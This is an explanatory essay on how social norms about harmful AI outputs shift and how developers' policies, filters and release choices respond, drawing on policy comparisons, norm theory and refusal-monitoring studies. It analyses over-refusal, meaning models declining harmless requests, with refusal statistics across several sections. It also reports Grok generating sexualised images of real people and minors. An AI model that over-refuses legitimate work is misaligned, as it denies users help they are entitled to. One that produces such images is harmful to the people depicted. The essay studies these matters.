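# How social norms about harmful AI outputs change and how they shape what developers release

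## Harmful outputs, the limits developers set, and the choices in a release

Social norms about harmful AI outputs are shared expectations about what an AI model should and should not produce. They vary between countries and groups, and they change, sometimes within a few years. In February 2021, OpenAI confirmed that customers could not use its models to build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. Its current *Usage policies* (2026) contain no such ban. Developers, the companies and research groups that build models, face critics who want tighter limits and others who want looser ones. They respond through release decisions, which cover whether to make a model or feature available, when, to whom and with what limits.

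A harmful output is text, an image, code or other content from a model that injures someone, helps someone injure others, or that most people find unacceptable. The boundary separates the outputs people expect a model to give from those they expect it to withhold, and it is always specific to a time and a group of people.

Some harmful outputs injure an identifiable person. A sexual image of a real woman who never agreed to it is the clearest case, since making and sharing the image is itself the injury. Hardly anyone defends such images, and people mostly argue about who should prevent them and how. In January 2026, after widespread criticism, Elon Musk's AI company xAI stopped its chatbot Grok from creating sexualised images of real people, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

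Other outputs do damage only if somebody acts on them. Code that breaks into a hospital's servers is useful both to criminals and to the engineers who test the hospital's defences, so it is often hard to tell from the wording of a request how the code will be used. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models bans creating malware but allows security testing by people who own the system or have the owner's permission.

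People disagree about whether offensive or biased outputs have caused any harm, and more testing of the model will not resolve that disagreement. One reader takes a joke about a religion as satire, while another takes it as hate speech. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman (2023) observed that religion, culture and personal belief influence what counts as an appropriate output, and that sexual content some cultures find harmless may be subject to local law elsewhere.

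### Where a developer can set a limit

Developers can first limit harmful outputs when they choose the training data. Klyman (2024) reports in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that OpenAI reduced the amount of erotic material in GPT-4's training data. This kind of limit is the slowest to change because the developer has to train the model again, which can take months for a large model. Outsiders rarely see the data and mostly depend on what the developer chooses to report.

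A developer can also train the finished model to decline some requests. The common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of sample answers steer the model towards some responses and away from others. Meta used it on Llama 2 to reduce help with crime, hateful content and unqualified medical or legal advice. Revising this training takes less time than building a new model, perhaps weeks. Outsiders can detect an unannounced revision only by repeating the same questions and comparing the answers. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports such tests from July to September 2025. DeepSeek's models flagged 2.5% of responses in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but the two versions differed in the categories they refused. A steady overall refusal rate could therefore hide a change in what a model declines.

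Safety classifiers are systems separate from the model that check requests or outputs and block or reroute those they flag as risky. A developer can adjust one in hours or days without changing the model. Users notice when a request that worked last week now fails, but they usually cannot tell whether a classifier or the model is responsible. Choosing what a classifier should catch is a moral judgement as well as a technical one. Solaiman notes that the filter on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, mainly stopped sexual content and let violence and gore through.

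A usage policy is the developer's published list of what customers may not do, so it binds the user rather than the model. Developers can change it at any time, although they gave about a month's notice for the two most recent large revisions. OpenAI announced changes on 21 October 2026 that took effect on 20 November, and Anthropic published its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) on 8 October with a start date of 12 November. Outsiders can see these changes better than any others. OpenAI's public changelog goes back to 2021, and Anthropic keeps superseded versions online, including its *Usage Policy* (2024).

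Even so, developers can leave details out of a changelog. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a line that prohibited "military and warfare" uses, which Klyman links to partnerships with militaries. The changelog's only entry for that month lists clearer wording and more service-specific guidance.

Behaviour specifications are published accounts of how a model should respond, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Klyman, who calls them model behaviour policies, notes that they usually cover more than usage policies do. For example, many developers train their models to be polite without forbidding customers to generate rude text. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) includes a short list of content that Google tries to stop its models from generating, including hate speech and medical advice contrary to scientific consensus. A developer can quickly revise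 and publish such a document, but the model's behaviour changes only when the developer retrains it or changes its instructions or filters, and readers cannot tell from the document whether that has happened.

Finally, a developer can control who gets access. It can close a customer's account on a hosted service within minutes, and the public may not know. OpenAI once required customers to register the applications they built, but in November 2022 it replaced this requirement with automated and manual monitoring for violations. The change gave more people access and meant that checks took place after they had started using the service.

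An AI tool's outputs can depart widely from its developer's written rules. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had produced images of minors in minimal clothing, although xAI's own policy prohibited the sexualisation of children. Within two weeks, xAI changed the technical limit on the tool rather than the policy.

### Over-refusal and missed harm

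Any limit on outputs can lead to two kinds of error. In an over-refusal, the model refuses a harmless request, such as one from a nurse who asks what dose of a drug would be fatal so they can stay well below it. In a missed harm, the model or its filters let a harmful request through.

These errors are hard to reduce together. A typical classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system blocks. In practice, no threshold separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, because a thief and a tester whom a company hired to attack its own network may type the same sentence. Lowering the threshold blocks more thieves but also more testers, and raising it lets more of both through. To reduce both errors, the developer needs a better classifier or information that the request does not contain, such as proof of who is asking.

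Developers know that their filters also block people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic measured how often Claude 3 refused harmless prompts, and it tells customers in its current policy that being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation". It also offers verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which approved customers can get adjusted safeguards.

Mistaken refusals are also usually easier to notice than harmful answers. A user whose harmless question is refused knows at once and can post a screenshot, but a developer may never learn that its model helped someone plan an attack. Some harm is visible because users publish it themselves, as they did with Grok's images on the social network X. Much of it is not, so complaints are a poor guide to which error is more common.

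The number of errors also depends on where the boundary lies. If most people come to find the joke about religion acceptable, a refusal they once thought correct becomes an over-refusal, even though the model hasn't changed.

### The range of release options

Checking who is asking is one of many options for releasing a model. These options are usually arranged along a gradient from closed to open, following Solaiman, who worked in 2023 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The examples below are Solaiman's and reflect how each developer first released the system.

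| Level | What outsiders receive | Example | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher | Yes; it can open access later |
| Gradual or staged | Access in steps, with time between them to watch for harm | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Only until it publishes the parameters |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | Midjourney | Yes |
| Cloud-based or API | A programming connection on which customers can build | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Yes |
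| Downloadable | The model's parameters, without every other component | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Parameters, training data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM | No |

The most closed option is an unreleased model that only the developer's staff use. Under vetted access, a developer gives a more capable or less restricted model only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Developers can apply this restriction to a hosted service or an API, so Solaiman treats gating as a separate decision. The bottom two rows are both open weights, meaning that people can download the parameters (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) and run the model on their own machines.

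A developer can shut down a service that runs on its own computers, but it cannot withdraw a file that other people have copied. Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, a language model, within three days, after people pointed out risks such as the generation of disinformation. Restrictions on downloads can also fail. Stability AI planned to release Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a hosted version, but somebody leaked the parameters 12 days later. Even closing a hosted service prevents only future outputs, because images already in circulation remain there.

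A developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, which favours starting closed but does not show that developers should stay closed. Solaiman argues for openness because closed release concentrates power in a few rich companies, most of them in Western countries, and prevents outside researchers from examining systems that affect people everywhere. More open release makes auditing and research easier but misuse harder to control. In Solaiman's record of systems from 2018 to 2022, large companies moved towards closed release after OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, while most of the fully open systems came from groups founded on a commitment to openness.

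### What usage policies forbid

Developers who publish open weights keep very few of the limits described above. Users can remove the refusals trained into the model, which leaves only the text of a licence. Many developers write long licences anyway. Klyman collected the April 2024 policies of 30 developers, 12 of which released the weights of their main models, and counted 127 distinct prohibited uses. Open developers prohibited 24.5 uses on average and closed developers 20. One of Klyman's explanations is that a ban places little burden on a developer with no means of enforcing it. Another is that open developers often reuse standard licences that already include a set of restrictions.

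Prohibited uses varied widely among developers. Anthropic listed 69, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates only 6. Nine start-ups banned political uses such as campaigning and lobbying, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Seven developers had explicit rules on weapons, and four had explicit rules on content that promotes eating disorders. The Chinese developers Baidu and DeepSeek prohibited content "undermining the state's religious policy", wording that follows Chinese government requirements.

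Misinformation was among the most common explicit bans, appearing in 26 of the 30 policies, while 21 explicitly banned child sexual abuse material and other harm to children. Klyman takes this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm or legal liability. That may be right, but the figures are weak evidence for it because all 30 policies also banned unlawful content. That ban covered child abuse even without a separate clause, but most misinformation is legal, so developers need a separate clause to ban it.

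Enforcement was harder to study. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that, of ten leading developers whose policies were catalogued in 2023, three disclosed how they enforced them and two gave users any justification for enforcement decisions. Klyman adds that the policies shift responsibility from developers to users, which makes some sense when the user is a company with lawyers but very little when the user is a person in distress asking a chatbot about self-harm.

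Later work found the same unevenness among the largest companies. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI as of November 2025 and judged Anthropic's the most extensive. They also noticed terms that fit poorly with the companies' products. OpenAI's service terms stated that its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, but the company launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026.

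Three of those five companies' policies have changed since that comparison. Anthropic's and OpenAI's current policies date from November 2026. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which now covers Grok, took effect in August. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has not changed since December 2024.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content about adults | Bans all explicit content, including erotic chat | No general ban; bans sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content | Bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification | No general ban; bans undressing real people and pornographic likenesses |
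| Attacks on computers | Bans malware and unauthorised access; permits authorised testing | Bans malicious or abusive cyber activity | Bans help with phishing and malware | Bans hacking and phishing |
| Elections | Bans deception and voter suppression, not campaigning as such | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes | No specific clause |
| Exceptions | Verification programmes; tailored contracts for some governments | Case by case, for approved partners | Education, documentary, science, art, or large public benefit | Official testers, or written consent, for bypassing safeguards |

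All four forbid sexual images of real people without their consent. They differ on erotica and politics, which also divide the public. A developer whose policy permits erotic writing can still train its model to refuse requests for it.

OpenAI's ban on campaigning is also narrower than it sounds, because its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines the term as scaled messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Anthropic has dropped a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. The same revision gathered Anthropic's scattered rules against fake accounts and fabricated news sites into a new section and added a rule against sustained abuse of its models, so it loosened the policy in one respect and tightened it in another. Other revisions change only the wording. When Google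 last updated its policy, it added explicit examples, including non-consensual intimate imagery, but Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* told users that neither the rules nor their enforcement had changed.

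## What a social norm is and how one changes

Social norms depend on what people expect of one another. Developers have far less control over those expectations than over their own policies, which they can rewrite whenever they like.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, gives a definition precise enough to test. It starts with a rule R, a population P, and a type of situation S in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. R is a social norm in P if a large enough share of P meets two conditions:

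1. *Contingency.* Each of these people knows that R exists and that it applies in S.
2. *Conditional preference.* Each of them prefers to follow R in S, provided that they believe two things:
   - (a) enough of P follows R in S (an empirical expectation);
   - (b) enough of P expects them to follow R (a normative expectation). Some people need more than this, and comply only if they believe that those others also want them to follow R and may punish or reward them.

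A norm can therefore exist while nobody follows it. R is a norm as long as some people would follow it if they thought others did, but these people follow it only when they believe that (a) and (b) hold. A norm can also be invisible in people's behaviour. Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help they would have to repay. An observer would not have seen anyone follow or break the norm of reciprocity.

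Developers follow or break norms about AI outputs when they decide what to release, and users do so when they decide what to request and share. Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, to show how a norm affects such decisions. In a version about AI, two developers each decide whether to release an image tool that is likely to cause public anger at the whole industry. The money column below uses Bicchieri's payoffs.

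| This developer | The other developer | Money for this developer | Ranking if it cares only about money | Ranking if it follows the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds | Withholds | 3 | 2nd | 1st |
| Withholds | Releases | 0 | 4th | 4th |
| Releases | Withholds | 4 | 1st | 3rd |
| Releases | Releases | 1 | 3rd | 2nd |

A developer that cares only about money releases the tool whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Two such developers get 1 each when they could have had 3. A norm follower most prefers that both withhold, but would rather release than withhold alone, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Two norm followers can settle stably on either withholding or releasing, and they can switch from one to the other if their expectations change, even if their values stay the same.

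### Norms, laws, company rules, habits and private morals

One test of whether someone is following a social norm is whether they would stop if they came to believe that other people had stopped complying and no longer expected them to comply.

A person may keep obeying a law because the state can still fine or imprison them for breaking it. Penalties for breaking a social norm are informal, ranging from gossip to ostracism, and sometimes there are none. A company rule resembles a law in that someone wrote it down and set penalties for breaking it. For example, Anthropic tells users that it may warn them or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access if it suspects a violation.

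Habits do not depend on other people. Bicchieri's example is brushing one's teeth, and a programmer who types "please" to a chatbot without thinking is probably also acting from habit. A private moral view also persists when others do not share it. An engineer who thinks it wrong to build a tool that undresses people in photographs will refuse even if every competitor sells one.

Developers often have several reasons for the same conduct. A developer may block sexual images of children because the law requires it, because its staff find them abhorrent, and because the rest of the industry would shun it otherwise. To learn how much the norm itself affects the developer's behavior, one would have to find a place where the law is weak or a time when competitors stop complying.

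### A company rule against cruelty to AI models

Anthropic's latest policy is a hard case for these distinctions. It bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards the company's models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). Anthropic said the ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research on models remain allowed. On the day of the announcement, The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* (2026) ridiculed the rule and likened swearing at Claude to swearing at a malfunctioning toaster.

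The rule limits what users do to a model rather than what the model produces, but it is an example of a company writing a rule before the public agrees on anything. Press coverage has probably made some users aware of it. They have little way of knowing whether others comply, because most conversations with Claude are private. Many may assume, correctly, that few people spend hours tormenting a chatbot, but most people who don't do it have no wish to.

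Normative expectations look even weaker. The A.V. Club evidently expected its readers to find the idea absurd, though one joke on an entertainment site is weak evidence of what the public thinks. People who believe a model cannot suffer may not see the conflict of interest that Bicchieri's definition requires, because in their view the user's cruelty harms nobody.

A company rule without shared expectations is therefore not a social norm. A user who stops insulting Claude only to keep an account is obeying Anthropic, and a user who would never insult Claude even without the rule may be acting on a private moral view. The threat of suspension does not make the rule a social norm, because the sanctions in Bicchieri's definition come from other members of the population.

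The answer could differ for some people in the technology industry, who may already expect one another to treat models decently. The A.V. Club also mentions that "AI torture chamber" research had recently upset them. Outside that group, the mockery of Anthropic is itself an informal sanction, and it suggests that some people hold a contrary norm against treating software as though it had feelings. Anthropic's rule would have become a norm among users if people who posted screenshots of their cruelty lost friends over it and others held back for fear of the same.

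### Campaigners and the norm life cycle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports the argument that there is no simple way to change a social norm deliberately, whereas a legislature can change a law. A norm can also persist despite doing serious harm. Corruption, for example, persists even in societies that it has brought close to collapse. Yet some norms change abruptly. Smoking in public without asking permission was once ordinary and is now unacceptable in many places.

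In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a life cycle for norms among states. It begins with norm entrepreneurs, people or bodies that campaign for a new norm. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker so shaken by the battle of Solferino in 1859 that he helped found what became the Red Cross. The organisation had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medics as spoils of war. If campaigners win over enough important states, a cascade follows, in which other states adopt the norm to gain legitimacy, fit in or think well of themselves. The last stage is internalisation, when people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

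Women's suffrage followed this pattern. Twenty countries had adopted it by 1930, 82 years after the first American women's rights convention, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country adopted it without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards some did so without any domestic campaign. Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of countries have adopted them, and stressed that many never reach one.

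OpenAI acted as a norm entrepreneur in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 and encouraged other developers to consider doing the same. If norms about AI outputs follow the life cycle, the first developers to adopt a restriction will be under direct pressure, later ones will adopt it without any campaign against them, and those that refuse will begin to explain why. Finnemore and Sikkink saw the United States' justifications for keeping landmines in South Korea as a sign that it recognised the emerging norm against them. It would count against the life cycle if later developers tightened their limits only when a law took effect, or if holdouts felt no need to give reasons.

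The comparison with suffrage is imperfect because a single developer that publishes open weights can defeat the purpose of everyone else's restraint, whereas a country that denied women the vote did not take it away from women elsewhere. Finnemore and Sikkink allow for such cases by calling a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its aim without that state. For capabilities that anyone could download and misuse, every developer able to build them may be critical, and adoption by a third of the industry would be far from enough.

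### Thresholds and cascades

Finnemore and Sikkink conceded that nobody had a theory of why norms reach a tipping point when they do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already modeled one possible answer mathematically in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person finds it worthwhile to join in.

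In a hypothetical group of ten developers, each will block a type of output once a certain number of the others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one developer at each. The developer with threshold 0 blocks the output first. The developer with threshold 1 then blocks it, which makes two and meets the next developer's threshold, and so on until all ten have blocked it.

Suppose one threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the rest stay the same. The first developer still blocks the output, but the next most willing ones need to see two others do so and see only one, so the cascade stops. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of developers blocking the output has fallen from ten to one.

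More generally, let F(r) be the number of developers whose threshold is r or less. If r developers have acted in one round, F(r) will have acted by the next, and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the altered group, F(1) = 1, so it stops at one developer. But F(10) = 10 as well, so if all ten came to block the output, none would have a reason to quit blocking it. A law that forced any one of the nine holdouts to block the output would raise the count to two. That is enough for a developer with threshold 2 to act, and the rest would follow in turn.

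Cascades can also run backwards. Suppose all ten developers in the original group are blocking the output and a new owner makes the first one stop. The developer with threshold 9 now sees only eight others blocking and drops out. The developer with threshold 8 then sees only seven and drops out too, and this continues until no developer is blocking the output. If the one that stops first has a threshold of 4 instead, four developers keep blocking.

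Two industries with almost identical attitudes could therefore end up with opposite practices, so a survey of average opinion would poorly predict what developers do. Their behavior depends on the order in which they adopt a limit and how many others have already adopted it. It would count against the threshold explanation if all ten developers adopted a limit in the same week for separate reasons, or if one that had refused when eight others had the limit adopted it after several of them had dropped it.

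But anyone can invent thresholds after the event to fit whatever happened. Using developers' public promises to act if their competitors do would make the test fairer, because those promises state a threshold in advance. In the example, every developer also counts equally and can change its mind. A real developer probably watches its largest rival more closely than a small start-up, and one that has published a model's weights cannot rejoin the group later.

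### Scandals that reveal hidden opinions

Thresholds concern what people see others do, and people often hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for cases where social pressure leads people to publicly express views they don't hold. He used the idea to explain why the collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many of the governments' opponents. Many citizens had hidden their discontent, so each could believe that most others were loyal. As some began to protest openly, protest became safer for those who were slightly more afraid.

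People can also misjudge each other without anyone lying. Every landlord interviewed in Oregon in the early 1970s was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords were. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Bicchieri suggests that it can sustain norms that most people dislike, because each of them privately thinks they are the exception.

A scandal can end such a misunderstanding quickly. When users flooded X with Grok's sexualised images in January 2026, people who had objected to such tools in private could see that others objected too. On this account, the scandal changes people's beliefs about what others think more than it changes their own opinions, so a developer that had met little resistance would face much more within days.

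Scandals can also weaken norms. Bicchieri proposes that norms about private behaviour may last a long time because nobody sees the violations, then decay rapidly once people learn how common they are. If a leak showed that millions of respectable people used chatbots to write erotica, the embarrassment that restrains others might fade. A scandal's effect would therefore depend on whether it mainly revealed disapproval of the behaviour or how common the behaviour already was.

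Anonymous surveys are the best test of whether a scandal revealed opinions that people already held. If it did, a survey from the year before should show widespread disapproval that few had voiced. If the earlier survey shows indifference and a later one shows anger, the scandal changed people's minds, and Kuran's explanation is wrong for that case. Without the earlier survey, a claim about hidden preferences is almost impossible to refute, because one can always say that people held the opinion but hid it.

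### Widening concepts

People can also come to object to more outputs because their words for harm have broadened in meaning. The psychologist Nick Haslam called this concept creep in 2016. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, summarise the idea with the example of bullying. In the 1970s, researchers used the word for intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. Its meaning spread vertically, to milder conduct such as a single or unintended act, and horizontally, to new kinds of conduct such as shunning a colleague or harassing someone online. The broader meaning helps people recognise suffering that others used to overlook, but it can also make ordinary unpleasantness look like a disorder and make serious cases seem less serious.

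Seven experiments published in 2018 by the psychologists David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues point to one possible cause. In the simplest, people looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some participants, half of the dots came from the blue end throughout. For others, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, and as it fell they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even when the researchers warned them about it or offered them money to stay consistent.

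The team found the same shift in higher-stakes judgements. People who rated 800 computer-generated faces began to see neutral faces as threatening once threatening ones became rare. In another experiment, participants vetted 240 research proposals as if they sat on an ethics committee. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they started to reject proposals they would have approved earlier.

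Suppose a developer pays people to flag hateful outputs, and retraining removes nearly all the blatant ones. The raters may then begin to flag remarks they used to accept. If the developer trains its next model on their labels, that model will refuse more, although nobody decided to make the standard stricter. The share of flagged outputs may also barely fall, which would make the retraining look like a failure.

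A developer could check for this widening by mixing the same old outputs into the raters' queue every year. Stable ratings for those outputs would be evidence against it, and the developer would have to look elsewhere for the cause of any rise in complaints. The experiments are weaker evidence about whole societies. Participants worked in short sessions with no one to argue with, whereas the meaning of a word like "bullying" changed over decades of research, campaigning and law.

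### How the word "safety" has widened

Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has gradually widened in discussions of AI. Their baseline is the definition used by engineers who assess aircraft, power stations and similar systems, for whom a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health means death, injury or severe psychological damage, including the kind of mental overload that makes a pilot miss a warning.

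Fearnley and Habli find that the word has since come to cover milder harms, such as low mood or dependence on a chatbot. It also now covers different kinds of harm, including systemic injustice, as when a hiring system disadvantages a racial group, and the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their evidence includes a British government institute that listed bias and discrimination among its safety concerns, and research proposals to include offensive language and sexual content in safety tests. They attribute much of the change to the technology, since AI systems, unlike power stations, can hold conversations with lonely teenagers. They do not say whether the broader meaning is good or bad overall.

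Once people call a crude joke a safety problem, critics can press a developer about it in the same terms they would use for a bomb recipe. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from AI, objected to stretching the term "safety" this way in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024). Aguirre preferred to name each concern, so that people worried about deepfakes would talk about deepfakes. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes the opposite pressure, from governments and researchers who think a focus on physical harm is necessary but not enough.

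The case for creep is plausible but incomplete. Fearnley and Habli compare engineers with people who write about AI, and they acknowledge that some of the difference comes from this change of setting rather than from change over time. Researchers had also worried about biased and offensive outputs for years under headings such as ethics and fairness. Calling these worries safety concerns changes the vocabulary, but it does not show that anyone has become less tolerant of such outputs.

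Some changes have narrowed the range of harms that governments and developers address. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. OpenAI's policy no longer includes its old ban on tools that write tweets. If concepts of harm only widened, developers would keep adding milder harms to their lists and would seldom remove any, so each such removal is evidence against a one-way trend.

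### Getting used to an output

Levari and colleagues also ran the dot experiment in reverse. When blue dots became more common, people applied the word "blue" more narrowly. If judgements of harm change in the same way, people who see many offensive images may come to call only the worst of them "offensive". Habituation has a similar effect, since emotional reactions usually weaken with repetition.

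Organisations can grow used to danger as well. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on the January 1986 flight that killed its seven astronauts. Hot gas had been damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets since the shuttle programme's second flight in 1981, although the design did not allow for this. Engineers and managers investigated, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. Each safe return made slightly worse damage easier to accept the next time. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and stressed that the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures and did not think they were being reckless.

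Their mistake is easy to repeat because a safe outcome is some evidence of safety, though it can be weak evidence. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. A vehicle with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on each launch would complete 24 flights without one about 38% of the time (0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38). A developer that has released several models without a catastrophe is in a similar position, except that it may not learn of the harm its models have done.

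If habituation changes what people accept, tolerance should grow in small steps, as people compare each new output to the last one rather than to the original standard. People who have seen little AI content should react more strongly than heavy users to the same image. If both groups react alike, or if tolerance jumps after a public debate, something else is probably responsible. Heavy users might also have a good reason to react less strongly, such as having learned that an output seldom leads to harm. To distinguish learning from habituation, researchers could show both groups the same evidence about harm and see whether the gap closes.

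### The Overton window

In the 1990s Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, arranged the possible policies on an issue from least to most government control. At any moment, politicians who want to keep their jobs can support only a limited range of these policies, which became known as the Overton window. Overton thought that politicians mostly respond to the window, and that a think tank should therefore try to move it by changing public opinion.

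One could arrange positions on AI outputs in the same way, from banning image generators to removing every limit on them. The window is useful for describing which positions a company's chief executive can defend in public without losing customers or staff, but it does not explain why that range moves. A scandal, a cascade, the widening of a concept or familiarity could each move it, and an observer would describe the result the same way in every case.

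The idea of a single window of acceptable positions is also too simple when the public is divided. Game developers, parents' groups and religious leaders differ over which positions are acceptable, and a statement that makes a position respectable to one audience may discredit it with another.

Campaigners sometimes go further and conclude that an extreme demand will make a moderate one look reasonable. This claim, at least, can be tested. If a group called for a ban on all image generators, the tactic would have worked if support for a narrow ban on undressing tools then rose among people who had heard the demand, compared with similar people who had not. It would have backfired if support fell because the public now associated the narrow ban with extremists. Success stories are weak evidence that the tactic works, because people write histories of the campaigns that won and forget similar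 ones that failed.

A change in what people can say also doesn't guarantee a change in what they do. Executives might discuss erotic chatbots in interviews for a year without releasing one, and a developer might loosen a filter even though nobody in the company would publicly defend doing so.

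## How to tell whether the boundary has moved

Public opinion, written policy, a model's behaviour and a developer's enforcement can all change independently. Jacob Mchangama, who directs a think tank that campaigns for free expression, gives an example in FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*. In 2024 the think tank tested six chatbots with 268 prompts on lawful but controversial subjects, and they refused more than 40%. When it repeated the test in 2025, they refused about 25%. Yet fewer than half of respondents in each of the 33 countries it surveyed supported AI generating content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Mchangama reports only one round of that survey, so we can't tell from it whether public opinion was changing too.

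### What to measure

To detect a change in public opinion, researchers have to ask comparable groups of people the same question at intervals. Several surveys do this for AI, but mostly with questions about use, knowledge and trust. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 45% of American adults felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% eleven months earlier. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* draws on seven rounds of questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Repeated surveys on which requests a chatbot should refuse are hard to find. The Collective Intelligence Project could include such a question, since its *Global Dialogues* invites AI companies and governments to submit their own.

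Small changes to a survey can make its results hard to compare over time. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots, up substantially from 2024. But Pew changed the question's wording in 2026, and before then it asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots.

Under Bicchieri's definition, a social norm depends on what people expect of one another, so even a perfect record of people's own opinions over time would not be enough to detect a change in one. Researchers would also have to ask respondents what they think others believe and what they think chatbots actually do.

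Researchers can compare dated versions of a written policy, but a developer can change how it interprets a vague rule without changing the text. Mchangama's think tank, The Future of Free Speech (2025), examined the hate speech rules of eight companies. Only Mistral AI, a French developer, specified which groups its rule protected, and xAI had no hate speech rule. The think tank found that policies were still vague, although refusals had fallen since 2024. The comparison with 2024 is rough because the later test used newer models and its own set of 512 prompts.

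Measuring behaviour requires sending models the same requests repeatedly. Enforcement covers the filters around a model and the action a developer takes against users. Outsiders can test some filters, but only developers know how many accounts they suspend. Suspension counts also need to be compared with the number of users, since a growing service will probably suspend more people under the same rules.

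Researchers can easily confuse a filter's refusals with those of the model behind it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the two separately for 200 harmful prompts sent to each of 16 models. A filter blocked 2% of the requests, and the models declined 77% and complied at least partly with nearly all the rest.

### Tracking refusals over time

Yunlang Dai, Emma Lurie and colleagues built AI Watchman, the monitoring system behind *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, to repeat one test on the same models every two weeks. They took 401 social issues from a polling organisation's list of research topics, added 20 subjects heavily censored on the Chinese web, and sorted all 421 into 52 categories. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these issues and kept the version of each page fixed.

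The system sends a model the words "repeat after me" followed by a Wikipedia page, then searches the reply for phrases such as "I can't repeat". Wikipedia's tone is neutral, so a refusal is probably a reaction to the subject rather than to insults or swearing. Because the pages stay the same, any change in the results must come from the model, its filters, chance or the researchers' method.

In the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 refused to repeat 3.9% of the pages and its successor, GPT-5, refused 1.2%. Most of this gap has little to do with sensitive subjects, although it fits OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less often. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Without those refusals, the rates are about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 (3.9 × 0.302) and 1.1% for GPT-5 (1.2 × 0.948). This correction is uncertain because models' stated reasons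 are unreliable. GPT-4.1 cited length when it refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated more than 380 longer pages.

The method changed during the study as well. From 15 August 2025, the system shortened any text that a model had refused as too long and tried again, which turned some refusals into successes. The system also needed an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases for GPT-5. GPT-5 sometimes summarised a page or left out the sensitive parts, and the system doesn't count these replies as refusals.

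Counting refusals by matching phrases can give badly wrong results when models change how they word them. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those released by early 2026 did so in 0–4%. A search for only "I'm sorry" would have missed nearly all the later refusals, making it look as if models had almost stopped refusing.

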